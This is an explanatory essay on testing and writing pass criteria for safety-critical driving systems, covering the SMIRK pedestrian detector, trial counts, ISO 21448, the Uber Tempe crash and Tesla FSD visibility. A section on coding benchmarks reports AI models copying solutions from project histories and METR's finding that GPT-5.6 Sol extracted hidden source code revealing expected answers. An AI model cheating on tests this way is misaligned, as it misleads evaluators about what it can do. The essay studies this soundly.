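To decide whether the detector has found a pedestrian, the developers compare its box with the correct one. They use intersection over union, which is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. The developers chose 0.5 as the minimum score for a hit. A box that scores less counts as a false positive, even if there is a person inside it.

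This penalises small errors heavily when the person is small and far away. In SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 metres tall and 80 metres away is about 13 pixels high and perhaps 4 wide. If the detector draws a box of the right size but 2 pixels too far to the left, it shares 2 columns of pixels with the correct box and the two together cover 6, so the score is 0.33 and the detection counts as a false positive. At that distance, 2 pixels correspond to about 18 centimetres, well within the 50 centimetres that the position requirement allows.

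The same detection apparently counts as a miss too, since the hits and misses add up to the number of images with pedestrians. A tester who saw only the totals might think the detector had missed a child in one place and reported one that wasn't there in another.

SMIRK should brake if the child is in the car's path, as its developers say. The 0.1% limit was meant to prevent ghost braking, but in the independent tests with the anomaly detector on, all 23 false positives within 80 metres were pedestrians with badly placed bounding boxes, not geometric shapes.

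The simulator's box, which is treated as the correct one, can also be at fault. In one example from the paper, the detector's box fits the visible part of a pedestrian at the edge of the picture quite well. But the simulator's box is much larger, probably because a single pixel of the person is visible further down, so the score is only 0.3.

For a braking system, it may be better to match detections by position rather than by box overlap. A detection would count as a hit if it places the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. The tester could then reserve "false positive" for detections with no person nearby.

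### Two collisions that passed

SMIRK passes each of the 25 pedestrian scenarios if it "commences" emergency braking. It did so in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two.

In scenario 9, the pedestrian starts 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h), and the car hits her at 3.1 metres per second (11 km/h). Scenario 5 is the only one in which the pedestrian heads straight towards the car. She starts running from 20 metres away, and the car, travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), hits her at 15.99 metres per second.

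No car could have stopped in time in scenario 5, but one that braked at 8 metres per second squared from the first moment would have hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. If it had started braking half a second later, it would have hit her at about 39 km/h. SMIRK's brakes had almost no effect in the second or so before the impact.

The test measurements don't show why. They show no delay between the radar's first warning and the start of braking, but that delay would be zero even if the warning came late or the brakes were slow to take effect.

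The developers' explanation of the top-level requirement is stricter than their pass rule. They write that the car will stop if it can, and otherwise slow down to make the collision less severe. A pass rule that followed this would require the car not to touch the pedestrian if a reference driver could have stopped, and otherwise to hit the pedestrian no faster than that driver would have. Under the no-contact rule in FMVSS 127, the score would be 23 out of 25.

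### 99% or 97% of sequences

The requirement on consecutive images is a better idea than the one on accuracy, because it limits how often SMIRK misses a pedestrian in several images in a row. It allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table lists the limit as 3%.

Whether the limit is 3% or 1% affects the test result. In the independent tests, the detector alone had more than one miss in 0.13% of sequences, which passes at either limit. With the anomaly detector on, the figure was 2.3%, which passes at 3% but fails at 1%.

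SMIRK may not have broken its requirement. The first version of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, from April 2022, already required 99%, so the 3% doesn't come from that draft. One of the numbers may be a mistake, or the developers may have relaxed the limit without updating the requirement. A reviewer should check their test protocols in the public repository for the agreed limit before recording a failure.

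The difference between the two limits could be large on the road. Suppose a car has 100 encounters with pedestrians, each 40 images long, and misses one person completely while finding the others in every image. Exactly 1% of the sequences then contain more than one miss, so the car meets the 99% requirement. With a limit of 3%, it could miss three people completely. It would still find 97% of the pedestrians in the images, so it might also meet the limits on accuracy and misses.

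### Choosing what to count

Setting a better pass mark starts with choosing the unit, which is what counts as one success or failure. SMIRK's developers mostly counted images (frames), which are easy to produce. But the share of frames in which the detector finds a pedestrian doesn't show whether the car will stop in time. At 70 km/h, the car needs 33 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds at that speed. It can therefore miss her for the first 2 of the 4 seconds and still stop in time. If it finds her in those 2 seconds but loses her before it starts to brake, it may hit her.

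The natural unit for missed pedestrians is therefore an encounter, which begins when a collision becomes possible and ends when the car has stopped, passed or hit the person. Ghost braking can happen when nobody is there, so it makes more sense to count it per hour or per journey. SMIRK checks an image only when the radar has reported an imminent collision. If the camera takes 10 images per second and the radar reports five harmless objects an hour, for 4 seconds each, SMIRK checks 200 images an hour, and its limit of 0.1% allows one false positive every five hours. If it checked all 36,000 images taken in an hour, the same limit would allow 36 false positives an hour. To judge whether the limit is acceptable, a tester needs to know how often the radar gives such warnings.

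The requirement should also state the denominator, including which cases to exclude. If the denominator is encounters, someone has to decide whether to count a pedestrian who steps out too late for any car to stop. Excluding such cases is reasonable, but the rule for excluding them, like the choice of reference driver, has to be set before the test.

Developers also need to choose the slices in advance and decide whether each one has to reach the pass mark. SMIRK's developers listed the groups they would report separately, including children and running pedestrians, and kept the child and the road worker out of the training images to make the test fair. But they didn't say whether each group has to reach the pass mark or whether the results are only for information. They also had a group for male pedestrians instead of one for road workers. The road worker was the only man in the independent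 tests, so a reader can work out his results, but with a few more men in the data, the group's average would have hidden his misses.

With these choices made, a requirement for a system like SMIRK might read:

> At speeds of 20 to 70 km/h, the car shall stop without touching the pedestrian in at least 99% of encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course. This excludes encounters in which braking at 8 m/s², starting half a second after the pedestrian came into view, would not have stopped the car in time. The car shall meet the 99% separately for adults in ordinary clothes, children and road workers, with 95% confidence for each group.

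Somebody still has to justify the 99% pass mark, which would allow the car to hit up to one in every hundred pedestrians it could have avoided. That pass mark may be tolerable for a system that backs up an attentive driver, because the driver avoids most such encounters herself, but it would be far too low for a car without a driver.

### How many trials

The 95% confidence in that requirement determines how many encounters the tester needs. Suppose the car's true success rate is *p*, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it succeeds in one encounter is *p*, in two running it is *p* × *p*, and in *n* running it is *pⁿ*. The tester wants a car that only just falls short of the required rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If she allows no failures, she needs

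*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(*p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the sign, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*p*)

For 99%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so she needs 299 encounters without a failure.

| Required success rate | Encounters needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 93% | 42 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

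Dividing 3 by the allowed failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed. Each extra nine in the required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the test about ten times as long.

By the same formula, 25 successes in 25 scenarios would show only that the success rate is at least 89%, and only if the scenarios were a random sample of what the car will meet. SMIRK's developers chose theirs to cover combinations. This works well for finding faults, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate because rare combinations count as much as common ones. The tester needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately.

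Passing with no failures is also hard for a good system. A car with a true success rate of 99.5% exceeds the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure. If the tester allows one failure, she needs 473 encounters to keep the same confidence. She must choose between the two plans before starting. If she plans for 299, sees a failure and continues to 473, the car gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing by luck rises above 5%.

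Each slice needs its own tests, so the three groups in the example require 299 encounters each, or 897 in all. A car that succeeds in 99.9% of encounters has a 74% chance of passing for one group but only a 41% chance of passing for all three. With ten groups, its chance of passing for all of them would be about 5%. A tester who wants many slices therefore needs either larger samples that allow a few failures or a lower pass mark for each slice than for the whole.

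### Why frames aren't trials

At 10 images per second, a tester could collect 299 frames in half a minute, but the formula doesn't apply to them because it assumes that the trials are independent. A pedestrian hardly moves in a tenth of a second, and the light, the background and her clothes stay the same. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will almost certainly find her in the next. SMIRK's developers took this into account by keeping frames from the same sequence together when they divided up their training data. Otherwise, they would have trained the network on almost the same images that they used to check it.

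Suppose a tester films eight encounters of 40 frames each, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 320 frames. If she treats the frames as independent, she can claim a success rate above 99%. If the frames within an encounter always succeed or fail together, she has only eight independent trials and can claim only a rate of at least 69%.

The effective number of independent frames usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 40 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 20.5, so the 320 frames are equivalent to about 16 independent ones.

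Failures cluster in the same way. SMIRK's results count every overlapping sequence of five images, so losing a pedestrian for 2 seconds in the middle of an encounter spoils 22 sequences. The 3,499 bad sequences in the independent tests could come from about 160 of these 2-second lapses or nearly 900 very short ones. The failure percentage is the same in both cases, but the long lapses are much more dangerous.

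Encounters aren't always independent either. The independent tests used 202,712 images of pedestrians, but these came from 1,848 scripted walks by the same three figures, one of which was the road worker. The number of walks is a reasonable sample size for testing whether SMIRK finds pedestrians at different distances and angles, but the sample size is only three for testing whether it finds people it hasn't seen before.

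## When a test fails: system, test or requirement

A car that meets its pass mark can still fail some runs, and the tester has to find out whether the system, the test or the requirement was at fault. She can ask five questions before anyone changes anything.

| Question | Answer | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Was the situation valid and inside the operational design domain? | No | The test situation |
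| Were the label and the simulator right? | No | The label, the simulator or the scoring software |
| Could any system have passed? | No | The pass rule, or the requirement behind it |
| Would the requirement's owner call the behaviour wrong? | No | The requirement, or the tester's reading of it |
| Does another requirement demand the behaviour? | Yes | The requirements, once the owner has decided which takes priority |

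If none of these answers applies, the system needs fixing. The tester can usually answer the first two questions from her own records. If she skips them, she may ask the owner to judge something that never happened.

Suppose the depot cart clears a simulated crossroads only 1.2 seconds before a van arrives from the left, when the requirement is 2 seconds. If the van was doing 50 km/h in a depot with a limit of 30, the situation was outside the domain. If the scoring software placed the van closer than the simulator's log did, the scoring software needs fixing. If a warehouse hid the van until the cart had entered, a cart that slowed down before the corner might still have passed the test. If a guard had waved the cart through, it had to cross to meet another requirement.

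The tester should ask all five questions even if the first seems to settle it. A van that speeds through the depot every morning belongs in the domain, whatever the document specifies. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, also argue that a car without a driver must stay inside its domain and respond safely if something forces it out. A car that drives itself into a snowstorm may therefore pass the pedestrian requirement, which doesn't cover snow, but fail the requirement to stay in its domain.

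Two real cases show problems with the requirement. In the first, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Some robotaxis block emergency crews because they stop whenever they meet a situation they can't handle safely. Changing only the stopping behaviour could make the cars more likely to crash, so somebody has to decide what a car should do when it meets such a situation with a fire engine behind it. In the second, developers had programmed a driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The company had to recall the system even though it did what the developers had specified.

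### Insufficient specification, insufficient performance

ISO 21448 is an international standard about hazards that arise in a car even when nothing has broken. It divides their causes into two kinds. ISO (2022) defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that does the same. Both cause trouble only under particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. (Both definitions also cover a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep.)

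One of ISO's examples of insufficient specification is a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the following distance. Another is a car that can't handle an unusual road sign because its specification doesn't include it. If the specification includes the sign but the camera can't read it from far enough away, that is a performance insufficiency.

To tell whether the specification or the system's performance is insufficient, the tester can imagine a system that meets the specification perfectly. If that system would still behave dangerously in the tested situation, the specification is insufficient. If the real system is dangerous only because it falls short of the specification, its performance is insufficient.

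It is harder to tell whether the system or a requirement is at fault when a component is learned. Suppose a detector misses wheelchair users because the training data contain none. The requirement to detect pedestrians, including wheelchair users, was sound, so this looks like poor performance. But ISO also counts flaws in requirements derived from the specification as specification problems, and a data requirement that didn't mention wheelchair users would be insufficient. The repair is then to change that requirement and collect new images, since retraining on the old ones wouldn't help.

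ISO's distinction doesn't cover every disputed test. It has no category for a wrong label, and software bugs and broken hardware fall under another standard, ISO 26262. It also covers only faults that contribute to danger. If a requirement is so strict that safe cars fail it, the requirement is defective, but ISO wouldn't necessarily call it insufficient.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that these definitions are circular, because ISO explains hazardous behaviour through insufficiencies and insufficiencies through hazardous behaviour. In practice, a team has to decide which behaviour is hazardous before it can sort the causes. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but does not refer to a method for finding insufficient specifications. A team that follows the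 standard closely may therefore find more performance insufficiencies simply because it knows how to look for them.

### What Uber's design assumed about pedestrians

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says that the car's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

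The system predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to that type of object. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crossing. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement, and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.

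The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because the design didn't allow it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

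The five questions are fairly easy to answer here. Uber had restricted the tests by speed, road type and weather, but not by time of day, and the restrictions didn't exclude pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The woman was therefore within the domain, even though she was breaking Arizona law. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking, but Uber's software design didn't consider it.

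A better system could have passed the test. Within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It would have had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before the impact, which was more than 3 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian. The fifth question also matters, because the rule about false alarms required the one-second delay.

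In ISO's terms, the crash involved both kinds of insufficiency. The changing classifications were a performance problem, while the missing goal, the delay and the rule against hard braking were design problems. After the crash, Uber changed all three design rules and made the system keep its record of an object when the classification changed. It also let the car increase its braking four times as quickly. A rough calculation suggests that with this quicker braking and no delay, a car that reacted only 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 25 mph.

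Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of a failure in safety requirements. Their description is fair but incomplete. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### When people and the simulator disagree

The Tempe crash was clearly a failure, but in simulated tests the verdict often depends on one simple measure, such as whether the car stayed in its lane. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) compared this measure with the judgement of 50 people, who watched a simulated car on a screen and through virtual-reality headsets and rated its safety from 1 to 5.

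The people who rated the runs broadly agreed with the simulator, judging runs in which the car stayed in its lane to be safer than runs in which it didn't. Obstacles on the road made them rate runs as much less safe when the car left its lane, but made no significant difference when it stayed in its lane.

Some verdicts still differed. One participant thought a car was "driving well" although it left the road at the end, because it didn't hit anything. Conversely, the researchers show one car that passes the lane test while driving through a red light, and another that passes while ignoring a speed bump and heading for solid posts at 50 km/h. Both pass because the test measures only lane keeping. The tester should add a rule about red lights, but first she has to check the log to see whether the light changed too late for the car to respond, which the researchers couldn't tell.

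People's ratings aren't a perfect standard. In one study, participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, even though the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. They rated only two computer-generated routes, one with obstacles and one without. If a tester asks people to settle a dispute, she should at least show them all the same recording from the same viewpoint.

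If the tester investigated only failures, she would never review the red-light run, and the score would be biased. Suppose a car behaves correctly in 900 of 1,000 runs. The test wrongly fails 30 of those runs and wrongly passes 30 of the other 100, so the errors cancel out and the reported score is 90%, which is correct. If the team reviews only the failures, it corrects the 30 wrong failures but not the 30 wrong passes, and reports 93%. To avoid this, she should also review a random sample of passes.

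### Tests that rejected correct code

The same problems arise with software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. The model receives a description of a fault, which serves as the requirement, and changes the code. Tests that the model can't see then determine whether it succeeded.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Since OpenAI picked problems that its model struggled with, the rate for the whole set of 500 is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the set.

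In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One description asked for a diagram-drawing program to show variable types. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed before the tests checked any diagrams. Such a solution behaves correctly, so the test needs repair.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical program, but the tests covered three. If the owner wants all three faults fixed, she should add the other two to the description. Otherwise, she should remove the extra tests.

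A model can solve a problem even if the problem is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted. The third question should therefore be whether a system could have passed using only the information in the requirement and the situation.

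OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the set's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code to check whether a programmer could reasonably have worked out what the description left unclear. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, 200 tasks were counted as broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks. They judged each task before seeing the software's analysis, which is good practice for any disputed test.

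Some of the broken tasks had misleading descriptions, and others had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. Models pass many of these broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, failing only 144 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, it must have passed at least 56 other broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company has an interest in the result, because faulty tests can make its models look worse than they are. But the first audit also reported that OpenAI's own models had seen some of the answers in training, which reflects badly on them. The engineers in the second audit reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may contain more faults.

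### Three scores for one model

A model can also pass a test by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The scoring of such runs can greatly change the result.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

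| How to score an attempt that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scores vary because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise.

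METR normally scores cheating as failure. This fits a requirement to complete the task within its rules, and few owners would want an agent that breaks them. But the model might have been able to do the work without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

The tester also has to check what the instructions allowed. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions forbade looking at the hidden code, the system is at fault. If they didn't mention it and the owner objects, the requirement also needs a new sentence. Recording separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it stayed within scope on each run lets the owner see what happened without first settling the argument about scoring.

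### Rewriting the requirement until the system passes

A team that decides the requirement was at fault has to rewrite it, and there are good reasons to allow this. The first wording was a guess about situations that nobody had yet seen. The depot owner's first attempt would have let the cart pull out in front of a van that was about to move off. Circumstances also change, and Marko and colleagues give new traffic signs and rules as examples. ISO's standard includes a step for updating the specification after engineers change the function. Refusing to revise a requirement can also be dangerous. Uber's system needed a rule for people who cross the road away from crossings, and retraining its classifier on more pictures wouldn't have supplied one.

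The argument against changing the requirement is that it ends up being fitted to the system. Rewriting a sentence takes much less work than rebuilding a detector, which matters most just before a deadline. Suppose a car fails nine of 300 encounters, and in six of those the pedestrian was carrying an umbrella. The team notices that umbrellas hide people's heads and limits the requirement to pedestrians without them. If umbrellas appeared in 20 encounters, the car's score rises from 97% to 98.9%, although the car hasn't changed. One more exception of this kind would take it past 99%. After enough exceptions, the requirement only describes what the car already does, so testing the car against it can't reveal anything.

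Such changes can look like safety measures. Uber meant its one-second delay to improve safety, but the delay compensated for a system that Uber didn't trust to recognise real hazards. This made a weakness in performance part of the design.

A change in wording that turns a failure into a pass deserves more suspicion than one that makes the test harder. The tester can ask the owner whether she would have accepted the new wording before she saw the result. The tester can also apply the new wording to every earlier run. If it changes results only from fail to pass, the team may have written it to help the car pass.

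Four safeguards make it easier to tell honest revisions from dishonest ones. The first is a record of the reasons, which should contain the old and new wording, the run that prompted the change, the answers to the five questions, and the name of the person who approved it. The team should also publish the score under both wordings, as METR did with its three ways of counting. Readers who see "97% before the umbrella exception, 98.9% after" can judge the exception for themselves.

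The team also has to repeat the hazard analysis, because new wording changes what the car may do. For the umbrella exception, the team would ask how often people carry umbrellas on the car's routes and what happens when the car meets one. For Uber's one-second delay, it would ask what happens if the operator isn't looking. At 45 mph the car covers 20 metres in that time, and the system gave the operator no alert when the delay began. Marko and colleagues warn that a change can have side effects on functions that engineers have already tested, so the analysis has to cover more than the sentence that changed.

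The person who approves the change shouldn't have a stake in the product passing. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department and made its operational safety team independent of the developers and testers. Outside evaluators aren't always fully independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and didn't alter its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block some of them.

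Finally, the team needs fresh test data, because it chose the new wording to fit the old runs. Uber re-created the Tempe crash in simulation with its revised software and reported that the car would have braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. That check is necessary, but the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. To show that the new rules work in general, they would need to test with other pedestrians on other roads. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

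Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck, even when each test uses fresh data. Suppose a car's success rate is just short of the required 99%, and each new test of 299 encounters gives it a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team rewrites the requirement and tests again ten times, without making the task easier, the chance that the car passes at least once is 40%. A tester who expects up to ten attempts can keep the total near 5% by requiring 528 encounters without a failure each time. If the car still can't pass, the team has to improve it or narrow its permitted use.

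## Stating what the system can and cannot detect

A team that narrows its system's permitted use has to tell other people where the limits are. Bloomfield and colleagues advise doing this by stating which cases the system can detect. A detection statement is a written account of the cases in which people can and can't rely on the system to detect something, with the evidence.

Suppose Ann has finished testing the depot cart's vehicle detector. She could sort her results, which are invented here, as follows.

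| Part of the statement | Entry for the depot cart |
|---|---|
| Object and condition | A van in daylight, with a clean lens |
| Range | Up to 52 m |
| Measured rate, with uncertainty | 298 of 300 approaches, so at least 97.9% with 95% confidence |
| Tested and failed | Vans at dusk: 262 of 300 (87%). Forklifts whose loads hide the cab: 0 of 20 |
| Never tested | Mud on the lens |
| What the rest of the cart does | A laser scanner stops the cart for anything within 8 m in front. Nothing checks the lens for mud |

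Ann should write that the detector found none of those 20 forklifts, not that it "cannot detect" them. A detector that finds 13% of such forklifts would still miss 20 in a row about 6% of the time. "Cannot detect" is for cases where the design rules out detection. For example, no camera can show a van behind a warehouse wall, and retraining the detector won't change that.

The vans at dusk belong under "detects too rarely". The detector finds most of them, so more training images may help. Mud belongs under "not tested". If Ann writes that the detector fails when there is mud, the team may buy a sensor it doesn't need, but if she leaves mud out, readers may assume it makes no difference.

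### A statement for SMIRK

AMLAS calls for developers to log known errors, which engineers can use to decide how other parts of the car should respond. The log in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* covers people at the edge of the picture, distant children, and unfamiliar objects at close range. It omits the road worker, although he accounted for most of the misses within 50 metres in the independent tests.

SMIRK's original requirement was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. By combining the log with the conditions of use and the independent test results, a tester could set a much narrower statement beside it:

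In the simulator, SMIRK detects one upright pedestrian at a time, on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. In tests with one woman, one boy and one male road worker, it found the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that showed one within 80 metres.

| Case | Result | Status | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, at any tested distance | 99.9% of images | Detects | SMIRK brakes |
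| Boy within 80 m | 99.4% | Detects | SMIRK brakes |
| Road worker within 50 m | About 91% | Detects too rarely | SMIRK may ignore him from then on |
| Person at the edge of the picture | 78% | Detects too rarely | SMIRK usually checks the next image |
| Boy beyond 80 m | 76% | Detects too rarely | SMIRK checks again as the car gets closer |
| Unfamiliar object within 10 m | Check switched off | Cannot reject it as unfamiliar | SMIRK may brake for it |
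| Person outside the camera's 45-degree view | No test needed | Cannot detect | The driver has to brake |
| Person sitting, lying down or in a wheelchair; girls; groups; darkness, rain or fog | None | Not tested | The driver has to brake |

SMIRK has no display or sound to alert the driver, so she has to notice all of these cases by herself.

Someone who read only the original requirement would expect SMIRK to brake for a man lying in the road. The developers limited the detailed requirements to upright poses, so none of their tests covers this case.

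The 76% detection rate needs a margin of error. The detector found the boy in 12,803 of 16,838 images, which come from perhaps 200 walks. If the correlation between images from the same walk is 0.5, the images are equivalent to about 400 independent ones, and the range is roughly 72% to 80%, for this boy only. Treating all the images as independent would give a margin of less than 1 percentage point, which would be too small.

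Beyond 80 metres, the detector missed the woman and the road worker in only 10 of 33,688 images, so distance alone doesn't explain the result. The developers attribute it to the small number of pixels that a distant child takes up.

This weakness hardly affects SMIRK, because at 70 km/h it doesn't check a stationary person until they are 78 metres away. It would matter if someone reused the detector in a faster car, because at 90 km/h on a wet road, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop.

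The road worker's case is more serious because SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, whatever later images show. SMIRK also starts to brake as soon as it accepts an object as a pedestrian, so the first image in which the network detects the worker may determine whether SMIRK brakes for him.

All the wrong rejections came within 50 metres. A stationary person is that close at SMIRK's first check only if the car is travelling below 45 km/h, so SMIRK is most likely to ignore the road worker when the car is slow or he steps out late. It braked for him in all four system scenarios that included him and in four slightly altered repeats, but eight runs are too few to show that it does so reliably.

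The developers switched off the anomaly detector within 10 metres because it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. An object that SMIRK rejected at 12 metres stays rejected, so switching off the detector affects objects that first appear within 10 metres, such as a ball rolling out in front of the car.

### What to do about the gaps

The owner can forbid use in cases the system handles badly. For example, she could keep SMIRK off roads with roadworks if a map shows where they are. But the map won't show a worker who has stopped to clear a fallen branch, so she should find out how often the car would still meet such workers. A restriction like this can't rule out people lying in the road, because someone could fall over anywhere.

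A second sensor can cover a case that the owner can't exclude. Suppose a thermal camera also misses 9% of road workers. If its misses are independent of SMIRK's, both systems miss fewer than 1% of the workers. If it misses half of the workers that SMIRK misses, both miss 4.5%. The tester therefore has to run the two systems on the same scenes to see how often their misses overlap. If the car brakes whenever either system reports a person, she also has to measure ghost braking again, because each system adds its own false alarms.

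The owner can also accept a shortfall by signing a waiver, which records the reasons, the expected harm and the date it expires. Suppose a fleet has five encounters a year with road workers in SMIRK's weak range. SMIRK fails to respond to 9% of them, and the drivers brake in time for 99% of those. The fleet would hit a road worker about once every 220 years. Without drivers, it would hit one about every two years, so the owner couldn't reuse the waiver for driverless cars. The waiver must also include evidence for the 99% figure, because most of the safety comes from the drivers.

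If the owner can't exclude a case, cover it or justify the risk, she shouldn't deploy the system. One example is a driverless car that nobody has tested with people lying in the road, since it has no driver to brake for them.

### When the system doesn't know that it is blind

A limit on use is hard to enforce if the car can't detect when it has crossed that limit. For example, a camera system may detect no pedestrians because the road is empty or because thick fog hides them, and its output is the same in both cases.

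SMIRK's anomaly detector can't distinguish these situations, because it examines only objects that the network has already reported as pedestrians. If darkness stops the network from reporting any pedestrians, the anomaly detector never runs. An earlier version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it couldn't detect a cone or a ball, because these changed the image too little, so the developers replaced that version. They expect future designs to examine several parts of the image.

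Bloomfield and colleagues' templates include a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. An environmental guard works best if it doesn't depend entirely on the sensor it is checking. It could use a clock and the car's position to recognise night. To recognise fog, it could check whether the camera still detects lane markings that a map shows 60 metres ahead.

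Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to see the road, shows why this matters. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras can't see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the software might have affected three of the nine.

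NHTSA described this as a concern and had not found a defect. It upgraded the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. There may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

A monitor also has to react early enough. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 1 second to recognise fog and alert the driver, who needs another 3 seconds to take over. By then, the car is 120 metres into the fog.

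### Do warnings change what drivers do?

A manufacturer can list the limits in the manual, but the driver has to remember them and recognise when they apply. According to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

This is weak evidence about manuals, because a list of crashes leaves out drivers who remembered a warning and took over in time, and NHTSA doesn't report what the nine drivers had read. The crash in Tempe suggests that knowing about a limit isn't always enough, since Uber's training covered jaywalkers and the operator looked at her phone anyway.

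A driving simulator study would give better evidence. Half the drivers would read a manual with a fog warning, and half would read one without it. A week later, all of them would drive into fog with the system switched on. If the warning raised the share who took over in time from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 97 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could get a dashboard alert, which they wouldn't have to remember.

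Drivers also need a version of the statement that they can act on, such as "be ready to brake for people stepping out close to the car", rather than the testers' "78% at the edge of the picture".

### What manufacturers have to disclose

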